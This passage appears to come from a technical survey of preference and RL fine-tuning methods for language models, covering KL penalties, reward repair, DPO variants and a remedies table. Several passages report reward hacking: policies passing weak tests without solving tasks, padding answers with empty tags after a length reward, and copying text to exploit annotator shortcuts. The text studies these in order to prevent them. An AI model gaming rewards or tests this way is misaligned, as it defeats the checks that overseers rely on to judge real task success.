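Other results favour keeping a KL penalty even when a rule supplies the reward, partly because the penalty preserves variety among correct answers. If correct answers score 1 and all others score 0, every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum, whether it uses one solution or many. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that the KL penalty selects one of these policies. The optimum multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by the same factor, e^(1/β) before normalisation, so their relative frequencies stay the same. If the reference policy gives the only two correct solutions 6% and 2% of the time, the optimum at a very small β gives them about 75% and 25% of the time.

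The penalty's effect on stability is less predictable. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 solved the problem. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), by contrast, a GRPO run on arithmetic puzzles collapsed at around step 900 even with a coefficient of 0.001 and fully fresh answers. The paper's explanation is that the penalty restrains average drift but not the few answers to which the policy is especially sensitive. That test used only one coefficient. In another test from the same paper, training with an objective without probability ratios or clipping collapsed within 120 to 180 steps, and a strong enough KL penalty stabilised it.

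Stale data can also justify a penalty. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty stabilised runs in which generation lagged well behind training, though the terminal-agent runs suggest that this stability may come with somewhat lower reward. The case for a penalty is strongest when a learned model supplies the score, as the 1.5-billion-parameter judge runs show.

### Correcting the reward

Limiting drift does not correct the reward errors that make it harmful, and even automated tests can contain such errors. Ivison and colleagues had a language model check the tests for their terminal tasks. It judged that 76.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% gave away the answer. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired tasks scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, compared with 59.8% when trained on the original tasks. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1,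 the scores were 29.6% and 27.3%, a difference that may be due to chance.

A quick fix can create a new loophole. In the visual-spatial experiments, the policy sometimes left its reasoning section empty. After the researchers added a reward for length, some answers simply contained extra tags.

Developers who use a learned reward model can collect new comparisons as the policy changes. In the 2019 experiments on summarising Reddit posts, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during PPO. Annotators preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's answers. The new comparisons made no clear difference on two simpler tasks, which involved continuing a text in a given style.

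This approach requires annotators throughout training, and the run has to pause if they fall behind. It also cannot remove their biases. The summarisation policies mostly copied whole sentences from the post, and the researchers suspected that some annotators checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, more labels from them would have reinforced the copying.

Another option is to use several reward models and restrain the policy only where they disagree. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tried this with image generators. They compared each image with the others in its batch and calculated

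uncertainty = (win rate under the training reward) − (average win rate under two other reward models)

He et al. found that applying the KL penalty to roughly the 10% most uncertain images was enough to prevent exploitation. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats under the training reward minus the average share it beats under two other reward models. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch under the training reward, but only 40% and 50% under the others, has an uncertainty of 50 points. The two extra models were small, so they added little compute. The method also updated the reference policy periodically and rewarded variety. The uncertainty measure won't detect any error that all the reward models share, and results for images may not carry over to language.

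### Stopping DPO early or changing its loss

For DPO, the safeguard that needs the fewest resources is to save checkpoints, sample answers from each and keep the checkpoint with the best answers. This addresses the decline in quality late in training that doesn't show up in the loss, but it requires generating and judging a few hundred answers per checkpoint.

Changing the loss can make the choice of when to stop training less critical. Let t be an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. DPO scores each answer by log t and trains on the difference between two answers' scores. The chi-squared method instead uses log t + t, and its theoretical guarantee depends on how well the data cover a good policy. Pipano and colleagues proposed SquaredPO, which uses (log t)/t, and extended their Llama experiment on Reddit summaries to all three losses.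 The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' summaries to the original model's.

| Loss | Score for an answer | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log t | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| Chi-squared | t + log t | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | (log t) / t | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

The chi-squared method limits large increases in probability but offers little protection when preferred and rejected answers both become much less likely. In that case, t is close to zero, so the score is almost the same as DPO's.

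SquaredPO targets that joint decline. If a preferred answer has fallen to half its reference probability and a rejected one to a tenth, the difference between their scores is 1.6 with DPO and 21.6 with SquaredPO. SquaredPO reaches a given difference after a much smaller fall, so there is less pressure to lower both probabilities further. Its score also peaks when an answer is about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy, so the loss does not push a preferred answer's probability beyond that point.

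SquaredPO reduced persistent displacement. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 4.21% kept becoming less likely in every later epoch, compared with 99.63% under DPO. Preferred answers still became less likely with SquaredPO, but by less than with DPO.

SquaredPO adds no new setting to tune, and its results did not decline over four epochs. But DPO had the highest win rate in the table after one epoch, when the three losses performed almost equally on general benchmarks. A developer who stops DPO in time may gain nothing from switching to SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so its results might improve with tuning. All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

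A simpler remedy for displacement is to add a supervised loss on the preferred answers, −α · log π(y⁺|x), to the DPO loss. Lambert lists this as a common addition. The added term directly penalizes lowering the probability of preferred answers, but the developer has to choose its weight, α.

*Proximal Preference Optimization* adds PPO-style clipping and a KL penalty to DPO so that it can train repeatedly on the same data. In models of up to about 1 billion parameters, the paper reports much slower KL growth than with DPO, and similar or better preference accuracy. But the clipping applies only to answers in the dataset, so it cannot by itself stop probability from moving to answers outside it.

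### Limiting the margin

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(βΔ) − ε · log σ(−βΔ)

This gives the margin a finite limit, as real label noise does. IPO also limits the margin, using a squared loss. Both methods address overconfidence in uncertain labels and add almost no compute. In their study of margins, Xu and colleagues measured each preference method's accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, averaged over five runs.

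| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1% | 59.8% | 70.3% |
| DPO | 65.1% | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 64.1% | 59.8% | 70.6% |
| IPO | 64.2% | 59.7% | 70.3% |

Smoothing lowered DPO's accuracy by about 1 point on average, and IPO did little better than supervised fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO's reference policy already bounds the margin, so smoothing only weakens a useful gradient. This conflicts with their finding that DPO's margin keeps growing. Smoothing improved SimPO, which has no reference policy, by 1.1 points on average.

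IPO performed worse than DPO in the experiments by Qu and colleagues. For Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 8.6% with IPO, 19.2% with DPO and 6.8% for the supervised model. For Qwen3-8B, it was 14.9% with IPO and 17.2% with DPO. Models trained with IPO drifted and over-optimised less in Rafailov and colleagues' earlier experiments, but some of that stability may come from learning less. A different target margin might balance stability and learning better, but finding it takes extra runs.

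### Restoring DPO's gradient

If the gradient fades while the policy could still improve, limiting the margin is the wrong remedy. The method of Qu and colleagues, LSC-DPO, adjusts β to keep the average scaled margin, m · β, near a target z:

new β = β · exp( −η · (β · m − z) )

Here m is the average margin of the current batch and η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose β is 0.01, m is 80 nats, z is 0.4 and η is 0.1. The scaled margin β · m is then 0.8, and β falls by about 4%, to 0.0096. The controller is stable near its target when η · z is between 0 and 2, although m changes during training.

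LSC-DPO's gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 seem to depend on this feedback, because Llama's win rate was 22.7% with LSC-DPO but at most 20.3% when β changed on a fixed schedule.

The starting value of β still needs tuning in LSC-DPO. With Llama, its win rate fell from 22.7% at a starting β of 0.01 to 19.1% at 0.1 and 15.2% at 0.8. DPO was even more sensitive, falling to 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8. Raising the target gradient to make up for the weak signal early in training increased LSC-DPO's win rate at 0.8 to 19.7%.

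*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes setting β separately for each preference pair. The method estimates how the policy would behave with a slightly larger or smaller β, using reference outputs that DPO already calculates. In Qu and colleagues' tests, it improved on DPO by 0.4 points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen.

LSC-DPO reduces saturation by removing a restraint on drift. If the average margin reaches 400 nats, keeping β times that margin at a target of 0.4 requires lowering β to 0.001, and the loss then favours even larger margins. Higher benchmark scores do not rule out harmful changes elsewhere, so sampled answers need the same checks as with ordinary DPO.

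Fresh pairs address a different limit, the lack of new information in the dataset. They often improved on offline DPO in the earlier comparisons, but the policy has to be able to produce good answers in the first place. Xu and colleagues prove that after T rounds of K samples each, the gap in coverage is at most its initial size times

(1 − p)^(K·T)

where p is the smallest chance of sampling an answer that the data still lack. With 8 samples in each of 10 rounds, up to 45% of the gap can remain if p is 1%, and up to 92% if p is 0.1%. Each round also requires new answers and new labels, and a model that supplies the labels gives the policy something to exploit.

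### Matching the measure to the symptom

| Symptom | Measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A learned reward rises while judged quality falls | KL penalty, gradient penalty or fresh comparisons | Slower learning, tuning or new labels |
| Quality peaks early while KL keeps growing | Stop near the peak | Pilot runs and sampled evaluations |
| The KL penalty blocks useful progress | Reset the reference, or drop the penalty if a reliable rule gives the reward | More total drift |
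| Training collapses although the reward is correct | Reduce stale data and numerical mismatch, and limit drift from the generating policy | Engineering work |
| The policy passes tests without solving the task | Repair the tests | Checking every task |
| DPO answers get worse in later epochs | Keep an earlier checkpoint, or try SquaredPO | Sampled evaluations, or a new loss with less evidence behind it |
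| Preferred answers lose probability to worse ones | Remove pairs of very similar answers, add a supervised loss or try SquaredPO | Less data or more tuning |
| DPO's gradient fades too early | Adjust β during training | Possibly more drift |
| DPO has exhausted its dataset | Add fresh pairs | Generation, labels and a judge to exploit |
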